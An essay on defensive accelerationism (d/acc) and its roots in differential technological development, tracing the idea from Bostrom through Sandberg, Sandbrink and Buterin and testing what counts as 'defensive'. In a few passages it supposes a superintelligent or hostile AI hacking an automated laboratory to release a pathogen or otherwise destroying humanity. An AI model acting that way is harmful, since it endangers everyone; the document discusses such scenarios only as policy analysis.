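# Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) as a version of differential technological development

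## What was differential technological development before d/acc, and what prompted the new version?

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is the view that societies should speed up work on technologies that protect people, and that this protection should spread power rather than concentrate it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. "Differential" refers to differential technological development, the older principle of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Philosophers and policy researchers had discussed that principle for two decades before Buterin took it up.

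Vaccines show why the order of inventions can matter. Suppose the world will eventually have both cheap tools for making new pathogens and a way to produce a vaccine against any new pathogen within weeks. If the tools come first, then for some years a small group can start an epidemic that nobody knows how to stop. The world ends up with the same inventions if the vaccines come first, but it can already respond when the tools arrive. Buterin noted in 2023 that a customer could already design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory for synthesis and have the product within five days.

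In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. He points out that Chinese records describe inoculation against smallpox from 1549, and the practice may be centuries older. If vaccines had come first, he argues, the Americas would have escaped their great epidemics. That is probably too strong, since smallpox inoculation alone would not have stopped measles or influenza, and somebody would have had to offer it to the people at risk. But the order was an accident, and the reverse order would still have saved a great many lives.

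### Bostrom's two halves

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the principle of differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He began by arguing that governments probably cannot ban a technology effectively if it is feasible and promises large profits, because there are many independent states, surveillance has limits, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor big factories. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could end humanity if it let self-replicating machines loose in the natural environment.

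Bostrom thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to "accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", with priority for "those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, for example, he argued that societies should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and put off biological weapons for as long as they can. In nanotechnology, which builds devices atom by atom, he wanted defenses in place before many independent powers could attack, because nobody can take back a capability once many people have it.

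Some of Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to reach early now looks odd, because it included superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that superintelligence could shorten the gap between dangerous nanomachines and the defenses against them. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, replied in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as an application of the principle. In 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI. The definition of differential technological development has changed little since then, but opinions about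 what it covers have shifted with people's fears.

Nielsen also thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans, since house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Sandberg's survey of past bans gives this some support. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it, and in the 1990s the US government tried and mostly failed to hold back strong encryption. The treaties against blinding lasers and military weather modification have held up better, though few armies seem to have wanted either weapon. Sandberg finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, costly and visible facilities, when hardly anyone wants it, or when a single body both decides on the ban and enforces it. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. Nielsen's argument therefore works for harms that grow with the number of people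 who break a ban, but not for Bostrom's worst case, in which one violator is enough to cause the harm.

Bostrom restated the principle more fully in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Later writers, including Sandberg, often date the idea to this book, although the 2002 paper already contains the name and both halves of the principle. In the fuller version, which Bostrom repeated in a 2019 paper, the priority is to slow technologies that "raise the level of existential risk" and accelerate those that reduce such risks, whether from nature or from other technologies.

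The book also answers scientists who say that cutting research funding is futile because somebody will build any technology that is feasible. Bostrom put a strong form of this objection as the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He replied that even if this is true, funding can change when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. He added that researchers almost never call a proposal to *raise* their funding futile. *Differential technological development*, a digest of earlier writings on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the passage.

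Bostrom uses a small model to explain why a country might build a technology that does more harm than good. The technology gives the country that invents it a benefit *B* and imposes a larger total harm *H* on everybody. The country expects a rival to build the technology if it doesn't, so it expects to suffer its share of *H* either way. It therefore builds the technology to get *B*, and every other country can reason the same way.

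Mistakes have the same effect even when motives are good. Sandberg, Bostrom and Thomas Douglas had earlier described this as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that *N* laboratories decide independently whether to develop something harmful, and that each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at 5 percent and 20 laboratories, that is about 64 percent, and it approaches certainty as *N* grows. By the same reasoning, a protective technology still gets built if nineteen out of twenty funders wrongly pass it over. Sandberg thinks the accelerating half deserves more attention largely because it can start with one willing funder, while delay needs nearly everyone to cooperate.

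Another possible reply to Bostrom is that societies should speed up everything, since growth has made people richer and better at coping with trouble. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in the forum digest, answers that material progress must level off eventually, so a general speed-up makes the same history happen sooner. If the world of 1800 had magically become the world of 1900, people in the nineteenth century would have lived much better, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years earlier. Avoiding extinction, by contrast, changes everything that comes after. This argument is persuasive for readers who give distant generations a great deal of weight, but those who care mostly about people alive now have more reason to want the general speed-up.

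### The 2022 version

For most of this time the idea circulated among people who already worried about existential risk. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, tried to bring it to a wider public of researchers and policymakers, an aim that Sandbrink and colleagues stated when they announced the paper. They took clean energy as their model. Governments did not wait for fossil fuels to disappear; they helped low-emission alternatives to arrive sooner. In the wording of the original working paper, the principle calls for "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". The delaying half remains, since the authors say it may be right to delay or halt technologies that increase risk. On the accelerating side they distinguish three kinds of technology, for which Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples in his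 own chapter:

- A *safety* technology modifies the risky technology itself. Carbon capture, fitted to a fossil-fuel power plant, reduces what the plant emits.
- A *defensive* technology lowers the risk without modifying its source. Sandberg's example is the seat belt, which leaves the basic car as it was.
- A *substitute* technology delivers the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

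The categories overlap (carmakers build seat belts into cars, for example), but they broaden the search for solutions. Someone worried about a dangerous technology can ask how to alter it, guard against it or do without it.

Timing also matters within a single project, because safety features added late are often resisted, adopted slowly or bypassed. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use. The armed forces resented them, adoption lagged for years, and officers may have set the codes to all zeros, according to one account that Sandberg cites.

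The principle is useful in practice only if people can tell in advance which technologies will raise or lower risk, and can change when they are developed. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. But people have sometimes failed to foresee how research would be used. In the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out in the Soviet Union how surfaces could avoid reflecting radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg argues that prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. For example, physicists could foresee that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

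Solar power is the best evidence that the timing of a technology can be changed. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total volume shipped. At that rate, ten doublings bring the price down to about 11 percent of what it was. Since the price falls with shipments rather than with time, people who buy early or subsidize buying can make modules cheap sooner. Sandberg warns that survivorship bias sometimes explains part of the shape of such curves, because analysts draw them for the technologies that succeeded.

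Sandbrink and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, in July 2024, after Buterin's essay. By then they had changed the name, but they kept the three kinds of technology and both conditions.

### Offense and defense

Buterin's version also relies on the idea of the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. The balance favors offense when an intruder can do in an afternoon what a company needs a month to prevent or repair, and defense when a modest wall can hold off a large army. Technology can shift the balance, and people have long tried to shift it on purpose. In China's Warring States era, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi developed methods of defensive warfare and taught them to cities under attack, to make aggression impractical. Sandberg suggests this may be the earliest attempt to speed up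 some technologies to limit the harm from others. Buterin uses "attack" broadly, for anything people do against the interests of others that those others feel a need to react to, so the idea covers epidemics, hacking and deception as well as war. People often disagree, however, about which side a given technology helps. The balance describes the relative difficulty at a given moment, and Bostrom's principle adds the order in which technologies arrive. That order matters because a world in which defense wins in the end can still go through some very bad years if the means of attack come first.

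### Autumn 2023

By late 2023, the public debate about technology had become focused on how fast it should develop. In October, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for building it through markets and capitalism. It rejected what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. The economist Noah Smith gave one of the more favorable responses, and the journalist Ezra Klein gave one of the more hostile.

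Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was gaining followers at the same time. The movement wants technology, and AI in particular, to advance as fast as possible. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), a critical account, its main arguments include the claims that everything good comes from growth, that free markets are the best way to organize a technological society, and that intelligence and energy use should feed each other without limit. Buterin had some sympathy for the movement. He thought American drug regulators were far too cautious, citing the delays to covid and malaria vaccines as evidence. But the movement's enthusiasm for military technology troubled him because it seemed to require believing that the dominant military power would reliably be in the right, now and in the future.

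Others wanted AI development to pause. Buterin summed up the AI safety movement's message to developers as "you should just stop". He thought this put the movement at a disadvantage, because it gave developers nothing to do, while e/acc told them they were already heroes.

Then in November the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had an unusual structure in which a nonprofit board was supposed to restrain the pursuit of profit if the company risked doing something catastrophic. Staff sided with Altman and threatened to resign en masse, and the attempt failed. Buterin considered the structure an "abject failure" because a few unaccountable people had made a major decision based on secret information and refused for days to explain it.

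His essay, published on 27 November, begins with the benefits of technology. Buterin considers them so large that a decade of delay would do great harm, and he points to a century of rising life expectancy that even two world wars barely interrupted. He argues that direction matters as well as speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead technology in the right direction. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate drew in engineers and money. He treats AI as a special case because most inventions are tools, while AI is a new kind of mind that might overtake its makers. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that it kills everyone at 5 to 10 percent on average. Even without extinction, he warns, automated surveillance and robot armies could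 make a dictatorship permanent. But he objects that too many of the plans for preventing such outcomes would give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that it behaves well. He proposes building protection that people can use without such a group, against physical, biological and digital attack and against deception.

Buterin traces the core idea of d/acc, that some technologies favor defense and should be promoted while others favor offense and should be discouraged, to differential technology development, and he refers readers to the 2022 Oxford paper. He describes d/acc to effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good, as a "re-branding" of their own idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He describes it to followers of e/acc as a more selective subspecies of e/acc.

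Two days later, in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) welcomed the essay as a serious attempt to work out what differential technological development would involve. He argued that if profit does not steer money toward the right technologies, somebody has to change what is profitable, as a carbon price does for emissions, and he noted that Buterin never says what that change should be. Safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply because those who pay for it cannot charge everyone who benefits.

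## What does d/acc count as "defensive"?

Anyone who wants to make defensive technology more profitable, as Nielsen urges, first has to decide which technologies count as defensive. Buterin gives no formal definition, but his essays and interviews contain the parts of one: a broad idea of attack and three tests for a technology.

Buterin counts any act against other people's interests that they feel the need to react to as an attack, even if it involves no weapon or crime. He adds in *My techno-optimism* that defense sometimes means protection from nature. But this definition doesn't settle who is in the right. If a journalist publishes leaked documents against a government's interests, the government can call that an attack. If the police then search the journalist's phone, the journalist can call that an attack too. Encryption protects journalists and drug dealers equally well. Since both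 sides of a quarrel can call themselves the defenders, d/acc needs another criterion to choose between them.

Buterin sees technology as an alternative to tolerating or punishing unwelcome behavior. He thinks toleration is usually right for offensive opinions and odd ways of life. He worries about punishment because groups without a central authority handle it badly. He saw this at Gitcoin Grants, which divides a pool of money among projects partly according to how many people support them. Some of the highest earners in one round were Twitter influencers whose work divided opinion, so he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's share. Many people hated the idea. He observes that even very democratic organizations often leave such decisions to a central board.

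A good defense can make the decision unnecessary. Faster vaccines give officials less reason to pursue people who spread a disease, and users who can block accounts and detect scams themselves have less reason to fight over censorship. Buterin doesn't think this works everywhere, and he doesn't want a world in which everyone has to wear body armor.

### Protection, independence and misuse

A technology passes the protection test if it makes defending people easier relative to attacking them. The test is relative because many inventions help both sides. Faster computers, for example, help both codemakers and codebreakers. In *d/acc* (2025), the sequel to his essay, Buterin asks for tools that work better for building and protecting than for destroying.

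A technology passes the independence test if people can use it without relying on a large central actor, such as a government or a dominant company. In 2023 Buterin treated this almost as a bonus, writing that some technologies make defense easier and some "even" allow it without such an actor. By 2025 he had made it part of the core idea, but in softer terms, asking only that protection not depend on giving central authorities *more* power. Air filters that a health ministry buys for schools would meet this softer requirement, because the ministry is a large central actor but gains no new power over the pupils.

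A sympathetic online response, *reply to vitalik on d acc* (2025), restates the idea as two axes, defense versus offense and small groups versus big ones, with priority for whatever a small group can deploy. The second axis isn't quite right. Taken alone, it would favor engineered viruses, and some of Buterin's favorite defenses need many participants. Community Notes, the system through which users of the social network X attach corrections to posts, works only if many people with different politics rate the same notes. Independence depends less on the number of people involved than on whether users have to trust somebody who could betray them.

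The misuse test comes from a remark Buterin makes about physical resilience. He recommends tools that help people live without long supply chains, partly because they are unlikely to turn out to be useful for offense. He doesn't state this as a general requirement, but it fits his wish for tools that suit protection better than destruction. The misuse test also rules out some devices that pass the protection test, because a device can help defenders a great deal now and still be easy to convert to offense later.

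A product can do well on one test of defensiveness and badly on another. Buterin praises Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, for keeping Ukraine connected during the war. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that do good, he hoped for a "Starlink of electricity" and of food. Starlink made Ukraine easier to defend, but one company controls the satellites and can cut off its customers, and an army can use the same connection to guide an attack.

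Buterin also admits that some of the technologies he wants to speed up are not really defensive. Pol.is, for example, is software that helps a divided community find points of agreement, and most of its users mean well. He says critics could fairly accuse him of shoehorning such tools into d/acc, and he suggests calling this "democracy acceleration". More recently, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), he has tried the less military-sounding term "sanctuary technology" for systems that give people safety and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom or agency.

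### Three meanings of the word

In international relations, "defensive" is mainly a military term. Scholars ask whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it, and a fortress counts as defensive because it favors whoever holds the ground. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, described much of history this way. Horse archery helped the Mongols conquer and massacre, people built better city fortifications, and then cannons arrived. Each change affected the size of states and who held power in them. The defender in such accounts is usually a state or city, and the classification doesn't depend on how its rulers treat the people inside.

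Sandbrink and colleagues use "defensive" in a sense that covers seat belts. Something defensive in this sense protects society, but not necessarily from an attacker, since most car crashes are accidents.

In d/acc, the defender is a person or a community, and the attacker can be anybody. *d/acc* lists private citizens, governments and superintelligent machines among those who might interfere with people's lives. The supplier of a defense can also be an attacker. Buterin warns in *My techno-optimism* about "weaponized interdependence", in which the operators of central services use their position to gather information, manipulate outcomes or exclude people. A defense does not make people safe, in this sense, if its supplier can then deprive them of something they need.

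These differences change which things count as defensive. East Germany's government called the Berlin Wall an anti-fascist protection rampart. A strategist might count a fortified border as defensive, but d/acc could not count this one, because its main use was to stop East Germans from leaving. Buterin does count solar panels and batteries, as physical resilience, because a village that makes its own electricity is harder to cut off. Sandbrink and colleagues would treat solar power as a substitute for coal rather than a defense.

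### Six cases

The table applies the three tests to six technologies, and its last column separates Buterin's own judgments from inferences. In DNA order screening, companies that make DNA check each order against a list of dangerous sequences before shipping it. In the version in the table, a central body keeps the list. AI interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer.

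| Technology | Makes protection easier? | Works without a central actor? | Hard to turn to offense? | Result, and whose judgment it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air filtration | Yes | Yes, any building owner can install it | Yes | Passes. Buterin's judgment, except on misuse (inference) |
| Closed-source vaccine | Yes | Partly, since outsiders cannot check it or make it | Mostly | Passes in part. Buterin's judgment on secrecy; the rest is inference |
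| Missile defense | Yes | No, an army runs it | Doubtful, since a shield makes it safer to attack others | Passes in part. Buterin calls it defensive; the rest is inference |
| Central screening of DNA orders | Yes, if nearly all suppliers take part | No | Mostly, though the screener may learn customers' secrets | Passes in part. Inference |
| Mass surveillance against terrorism | Perhaps | No | No, governments can use it against opponents | Fails. Inference from Buterin's general view of surveillance |
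| AI interpretability research | Probably | Only if outsiders can examine the model | Uncertain, since it may also help people build stronger models | Unsettled. Inference |

Air filtration is the easy case because it works on any airborne germ, whether from a laboratory or a market, without anyone having to obey an order. In the interview, Buterin listed it among the measures that need "zero authoritarianism" and perhaps $5 billion of government money at most.

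Buterin calls closed-source practices in biotechnology a mild form of central control because they help companies resist public scrutiny. Balvi, a fund that grew out of his charitable donations, requires the projects it supports to be open source. Concern about scrutiny is a reason to prefer an open vaccine to a closed one, but it would be a poor reason to refuse a closed one during an epidemic, because a vaccine with a secret recipe protects patients just as well. Nothing in Buterin's essays suggests that he would refuse it.

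Surveillance most clearly fails to count as defensive in d/acc's sense. Buterin described to 80,000 Hours how the Russian authorities let a protest go ahead, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and visit them days or weeks later. A camera network installed to catch bombers can do this without modification. *d/acc* describes a more extreme scenario, in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads encrypted video and audio for machines to interpret. Buterin presents this as a possible result of wanting defense and no longer caring about decentralization.

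Screening DNA orders is harder to judge. It addresses one of the dangers that worry Buterin most, and a device used at home could not replace it, because the aim is to stop someone else from obtaining a pathogen. It fails the independence test as strictly worded in 2023, but it might pass the softer 2025 version, provided the screeners could not read harmless orders or secretly add other things to the screening list. Buterin says that central control is a spectrum, which suggests that he would grade such schemes by degree. But he doesn't say how much independence he would give up for a given gain in safety, so two people could accept all three tests and still disagree about whether to make screening compulsory.

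### Weapons

Missile defense raises a wider problem, since most governments call their military spending "defense." Buterin told 80,000 Hours that Ukraine, without a navy, had cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. He said it might be good if such weapons made every island impossible to attack. But he thinks military technology very easily has unintended consequences. For example, an engineer who joins the field to help Ukraine may find a year later that the war in the news is in Gaza.

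By 2025 his distrust of military power had grown more specific. In *d/acc* he argues that militaries are the most likely culprits if superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe, because they are willing to do frightening things, they make mistakes, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from supply disruption rather than from the blast and radiation, so for physical protection he looks first to infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail. He calls this the most underrated physical defensive technology, ahead of missile shields, although "underrated" refers to how much attention it gets, not how many lives it would save.

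His caution is reasonable, because a drone boat that sinks a warship can also sink a grain ship. But Ukraine could not have driven off a fleet with harmless defenses such as solar panels, and a community that builds only harmless defenses will often still need an army to hold the border. The misuse test explains why d/acc doesn't celebrate weapons, but not how a country under attack could manage without them.

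### Can strength in one domain offset weakness in another?

Buterin sorts defenses into physical, biological, cyber and information domains, and nobody expects all of them to favor the defender. In the interview, Wiblin raised an objection from the computer scientist Wei Dai. Dai argues that if AI speeds up every branch of science, some branch will probably favor attackers, and one such branch could be enough to cause extinction or global chaos.

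Buterin answered that defense-dominant domains can compensate for an offense-dominant one, so an offense-dominant domain is not a failure by itself. Cannons made castles useless, he said, but it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago.

The example is weaker than it looks. Most cities have nothing that can reliably stop a large nuclear missile attack. Nuclear states have held back largely because they fear retaliation, which requires the victim to know who attacked. Buterin himself observes in *My techno-optimism* that artificial plagues are especially worrying because someone can release a virus without anyone knowing who made it. Cannons also never threatened everybody at once. When a castle fell, people elsewhere had time to learn from it, and they redesigned their walls over the following centuries.

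Whether compensation works depends on how the dangers are connected. Suppose each of the four domains independently carries a 2 percent risk of causing extinction in any year. The combined yearly risk is then 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 percent. Perfect defenses in three domains would cut it to 2 percent but no lower, because the total risk can't be smaller than the risk from the worst domain. At 2 percent a year, the chance of extinction within a century would still be 87 percent.

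Suppose instead that an attacker has to get through two domains in turn. A hostile AI might need to break into the computers of an automated laboratory and then make a pathogen that gets past biological defenses. If each step has a 50 percent chance of success, the attack succeeds 25 percent of the time. Better computer security that cut the chance of a break-in to 2 percent would cut the chance of the whole attack succeeding to 1 percent, even if biology still favored the attacker. Buterin has this kind of case in mind when he says that fixing cybersecurity would remove a whole class of scenarios in which a superintelligent AI destroys humanity by hacking. The benefit disappears if the attacker can bypass the computer security, for instance by bribing a technician.

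Strong defenses in other domains can also limit the damage after an attack. Stored food and local power would save many people after a war or an epidemic, but they would be useless if the attack left no survivors. So Buterin's claim holds for dangers that people can survive and for attacks that must pass through a well-defended domain. It fails for the kind of attack Dai was worried about, an extinction-level one that needs only one domain.

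Nielsen calls the extreme version a "recipe for ruin", a technology that could destroy civilization and would be trivial to make if people knew how. He points out that humanity has often dealt with new dangers through feedback, responding more strongly as the threat got worse, as it did with the ozone hole. He sees d/acc as a way to strengthen that feedback, and as very sensible if no recipes for ruin exist. If they do exist, he thinks better defenses in other fields would not help much, and the only workable protection is probably not to discover them.

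Buterin was less confident in the interview than the remark about compensation suggests. He thought defenders may well be able to manage the final state of technology, but that a sudden jump on the way there can break the assumptions that kept the peace. He expected such jumps for both attackers and defenders. Much better air purification might limit how fast any germ can spread, but he had no ready answer to an attacker who moved beyond germs to nanotechnology. He also accepted that some sectors might have to slow down.

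### Technologies that serve both sides

All of this assumes that people can tell which side a technology helps. Nielsen expects that to be "very tricky", and notes that many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. Nobody would call a vaccine offensive, yet a group can kill people by withholding one. A vaccine would therefore count as both offensive and defensive under a simple rule that calls a technology offensive if one group can use it to kill people in another, and defensive if a group can use it to save lives. Nielsen finds it easier to ask whose interest something serves, but that can also be hard to judge, because people who spread falsehoods often sincerely believe they are helping.

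A more practical approach is to ask which side would be better off if both had the technology. Buterin did this with AI programs that find mistakes in software. Such a program favors defense because developers can run it before they publish their software, while attackers can run it only afterward. If the program were good enough, the attackers would then find nothing.

The answer still depends on what people are defending. Somebody with an old internet router that no longer receives updates would be worse off in a world full of bug-finders. Wiblin suggested that people resemble the router, because nobody can rewrite the human body the way programmers can rewrite faulty code within hours. AI might then favor defense when machines attack machines and offense when machines attack people. Buterin replied that machines can also stand between people and attackers, as some cryptocurrency wallets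 already do when they warn users about suspicious payments. That reply works well for fraud, but the nearest equivalent for disease is cleaner air, which helps only against airborne germs.

A technology can also change sides over time. Buterin accepts this in *My techno-optimism*, along with the point that some technologies fall on both sides or on neither. He classes nuclear weapons as favoring offense and nuclear power as neutral. He argues that blurred edges are a reason to understand a principle better rather than to abandon it, and he uses freedom as a comparison. People disagree about whether high taxes reduce freedom by taking people's money or increase it by relieving them of worry, but they don't conclude that freedom is an empty idea.

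This reply is enough to show that the distinction means something, since air filters and nerve gas are different enough. But the comparison with freedom is less reassuring than Buterin suggests, for two reasons. Societies have courts and legislatures to settle hard cases about freedom, whereas d/acc has no such body and its supporters would be suspicious of one. And some of the hard cases for d/acc are in major fields. Military technology, surveillance and AI itself attract enormous sums of money, and they are where people most need to know whether a project is defensive.

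Those sums also give people a reason to claim the label. In the interview, Buterin granted that e/acc supporters could announce that they were building the defensive version of whatever they were already building. He had seen something similar in Ethereum, where he estimated that recommending a goal produced a 10 percent change in what people did and a 90 percent change in how they described it. Some people who call themselves d/acc, he notes in *d/acc*, openly say that their focus is offense. Wiblin raised the opposite abuse, in which opponents of a technology block it by saying that a more defensive one should always come first. Buterin replied that every ideology faces this problem, and that good slogans need "teeth" behind them. He is right about other ideologies, but he didn't say who should provide that enforcement.

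The tests work better for ranking projects than for classifying whole technologies. Because the principle is differential, a funder needs to know only whether one project would help defenders more than another, given who will control each and when it will arrive. A foundation choosing between cheaper air filters and a new missile interceptor can easily see that a hostile government would find the filters harder to misuse. The tests would help it much less in choosing between two AI laboratories that both describe their work as defensive.

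## What does d/acc add to earlier versions, and what does it drop?

D/acc has moved far from the principle it grew out of in its view of surveillance. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that societies should pursue "as vigorously as possible", because it would help governments enforce rules against dangerous inventions. Buterin sees it as a threat. Both want defenses to be developed before the means of attack, but they disagree about whom to trust to make that happen.

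The table compares five versions of the principle: Bostrom's 2002 paper, his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the 2022 paper by Sandbrink and colleagues, and Buterin's essays of 2023 and January 2025.

| Version | Goal | Who acts | Delay included? | Technologies favored | Attitude to central authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Prevent disasters that would end humanity or ruin its prospects for good | States together, or one powerful state as a last resort | Yes | Defenses, but also surveillance, intelligence enhancement and early superintelligence | Open to it, up to a world government |
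| 2014 | The same, with most attention to AI | Governments, research funders and AI developers | Yes | Anything that lowers existential risk | Treats worldwide control by one body as possible, for good or ill |
| 2022 | Reduce a particular risk from technology | Governments, charitable funders and companies | Yes, up to a complete halt | Safety, defensive and substitute technologies | Works through existing funding and regulation |
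| 2023 | Keep people both safe and free | Mainly builders, with governments as a fallback | In principle, but without a plan | Defenses that people can use without a central actor | Distrusts it |
| 2025 | The same, plus a better life | Builders and funders, with lawmakers for AI | For AI only, as a stopgap | The same, plus tools that help people thrive | Distrusts it, but accepts narrow controls that bind everyone equally |

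### Power, truth and openness

Earlier versions also considered politics. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that traditions that help democracies prosper are worth cultivating in almost any scenario. But he mentioned them alongside his list of technologies, and did not judge each technology by its effect on the distribution of power. He thought an advance that helps attack and defense equally could be welcome if a "responsible" country made it, because that country would gain a lead over its potential enemies. Buterin, by contrast, wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that the good side is in charge.

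This second criterion can change a decision even when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose a city can detect epidemics equally early by pooling everyone's medical records in a ministry or by testing sewage. A funder who cares only about the risk of an epidemic has no reason to prefer either method. A d/acc funder would choose sewage testing because it reveals much less about any individual. If the medical records gave an extra week's warning, the two funders might well disagree.

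Information defense is also new as a separate category. Earlier writers concentrated on weapons, pathogens and AI, although Sandberg mentions that language models will foreseeably help people produce scams and disinformation. Buterin separates information defense from cyber defense by whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees that a thief who empties a digital wallet is the attacker, but in an election each side may sincerely believe that the other is spreading lies.

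D/acc extends differential development to tools for sorting truth from falsehood, where it may work less well. Sandberg argues that a technological fix is more likely to succeed if people can judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Vaccines meet that condition, but these tools often do not. Community Notes partly avoids this problem by favoring corrections that users across the political spectrum approve, so nobody has to appoint an official judge of truth. But agreement among opponents is only a rough sign of accuracy, and they will never agree on some true statements.

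Buterin prefers open source for a similar reason. He wants outsiders to be able to check what protects them, and he feels most strongly about brain-computer interfaces. He told 80,000 Hours that closed source seems especially dangerous there because the hardware would literally read people's minds. The older principle also includes an argument for secrecy. Sandberg counts secret patents among the more successful ways of restraining a technology. The United States formalized patent secrecy in 1952, and the practice appears to have kept some inventions out of the public domain and reduced the work that built on them. Openness is much better suited to speeding up protective technologies than to delaying dangerous ones, since publishing a dangerous design makes it spread faster.

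### A message to builders

Sandbrink and colleagues addressed their 2022 principle to governments that fund research and regulate technology, to philanthropic funders, and to companies with social responsibility programs. Buterin writes mainly for people who build things. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described the usual theory of political change, in which activists persuade people to change the laws and the laws change behavior. He thinks ideas can also directly change what people want to build. He also thinks leading technologists are far from pure profit-seekers, and that many want to save the world and especially want to be the ones who save it.

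An appeal to engineers can work quickly, because an engineer who leaves an advertising company to work on air sensors doesn't need a new law or a treaty. But most engineers can only choose among jobs that somebody will pay for. Buterin partly accepts this. In *My techno-optimism*, he advises people to build profitable things but be much more selective about which ones, and he tells libertarians that d/acc accepts government intervention if cultural pressure fails.

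### From surviving to thriving

In the 2025 sequel, *d/acc*, Buterin added an axis to his chart of technologies, running from "survive" to "thrive". The hopeful parts of the first essay, such as software that helps communities reach agreement, now seemed to him disconnected from its argument about defense. He argued that safety alone doesn't make a good world and that people also need some idea of what to do with it. He also describes the overall goal of d/acc as both negative and positive freedom. Defensive technology mostly supplies negative freedom, which means that nobody interferes with a person. Positive freedom means that the person has the knowledge and resources to shape their own life.

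His main claim about the axis is that the same science often helps at both ends. Solar panels and batteries keep a village running when supplies fail and provide cheap power the rest of the time. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, protect people's privacy. They may also make patients more willing to share data with medical researchers, because the patients can be more confident that nobody will use it for anything else. Cheap imaging devices could help doctors treat tiny blood clots and could also help connect brains to computers.

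Some of the links are much more speculative. Long covid research has drawn attention to viruses that linger in the body, and Buterin notes signs that such viruses may contribute to Alzheimer's disease. He then suggests that clearing them from every kind of tissue may be the key to solving aging, a claim that goes far beyond the evidence he gives.

The new axis has a practical advantage, because products that people use every day can earn money between emergencies. An air filter that also removes smoke and pollen has buyers every year, whereas a stockpiled mask earns nothing until an epidemic. But almost every useful invention helps somebody thrive, and if that were enough to qualify, d/acc would be hard to tell apart from e/acc. The axis works best for choosing among technologies that are already defensive, although Buterin doesn't state such a rule.

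### A missing plan for delay

In his 2023 essay, Buterin says that technologies which favor offense "should be discouraged", but he doesn't explain how. He comes closest to a plan when he asks whether people might accept an outright ban on research into extremely advanced AI, perhaps with an exception for medicine, if the law also required developers to make the remaining models open source.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin offered Buterin a cynical explanation for the essay's popularity. Marc Andreessen and an account that campaigns against AI extinction risk had both shared it approvingly, perhaps because it avoided the question of whether to slow AI down. Buterin replied that policy has more than one dimension, and that he could probably achieve more by influencing what people build than by arguing about the overall speed of development.

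By January 2025 Buterin had changed his position. The criticism he found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who said good defenses might take half a century to build while superintelligence might be only a few years away. In *d/acc* he conceded that he had offered no specific strategy to "slow down the bad" beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He then proposed legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that proved too weak, a way to temporarily cut the world's AI computing power. Both proposals cover only AI, so d/acc still has no comparable plan for slowing other dangerous work, such as experiments that make pathogens more contagious.

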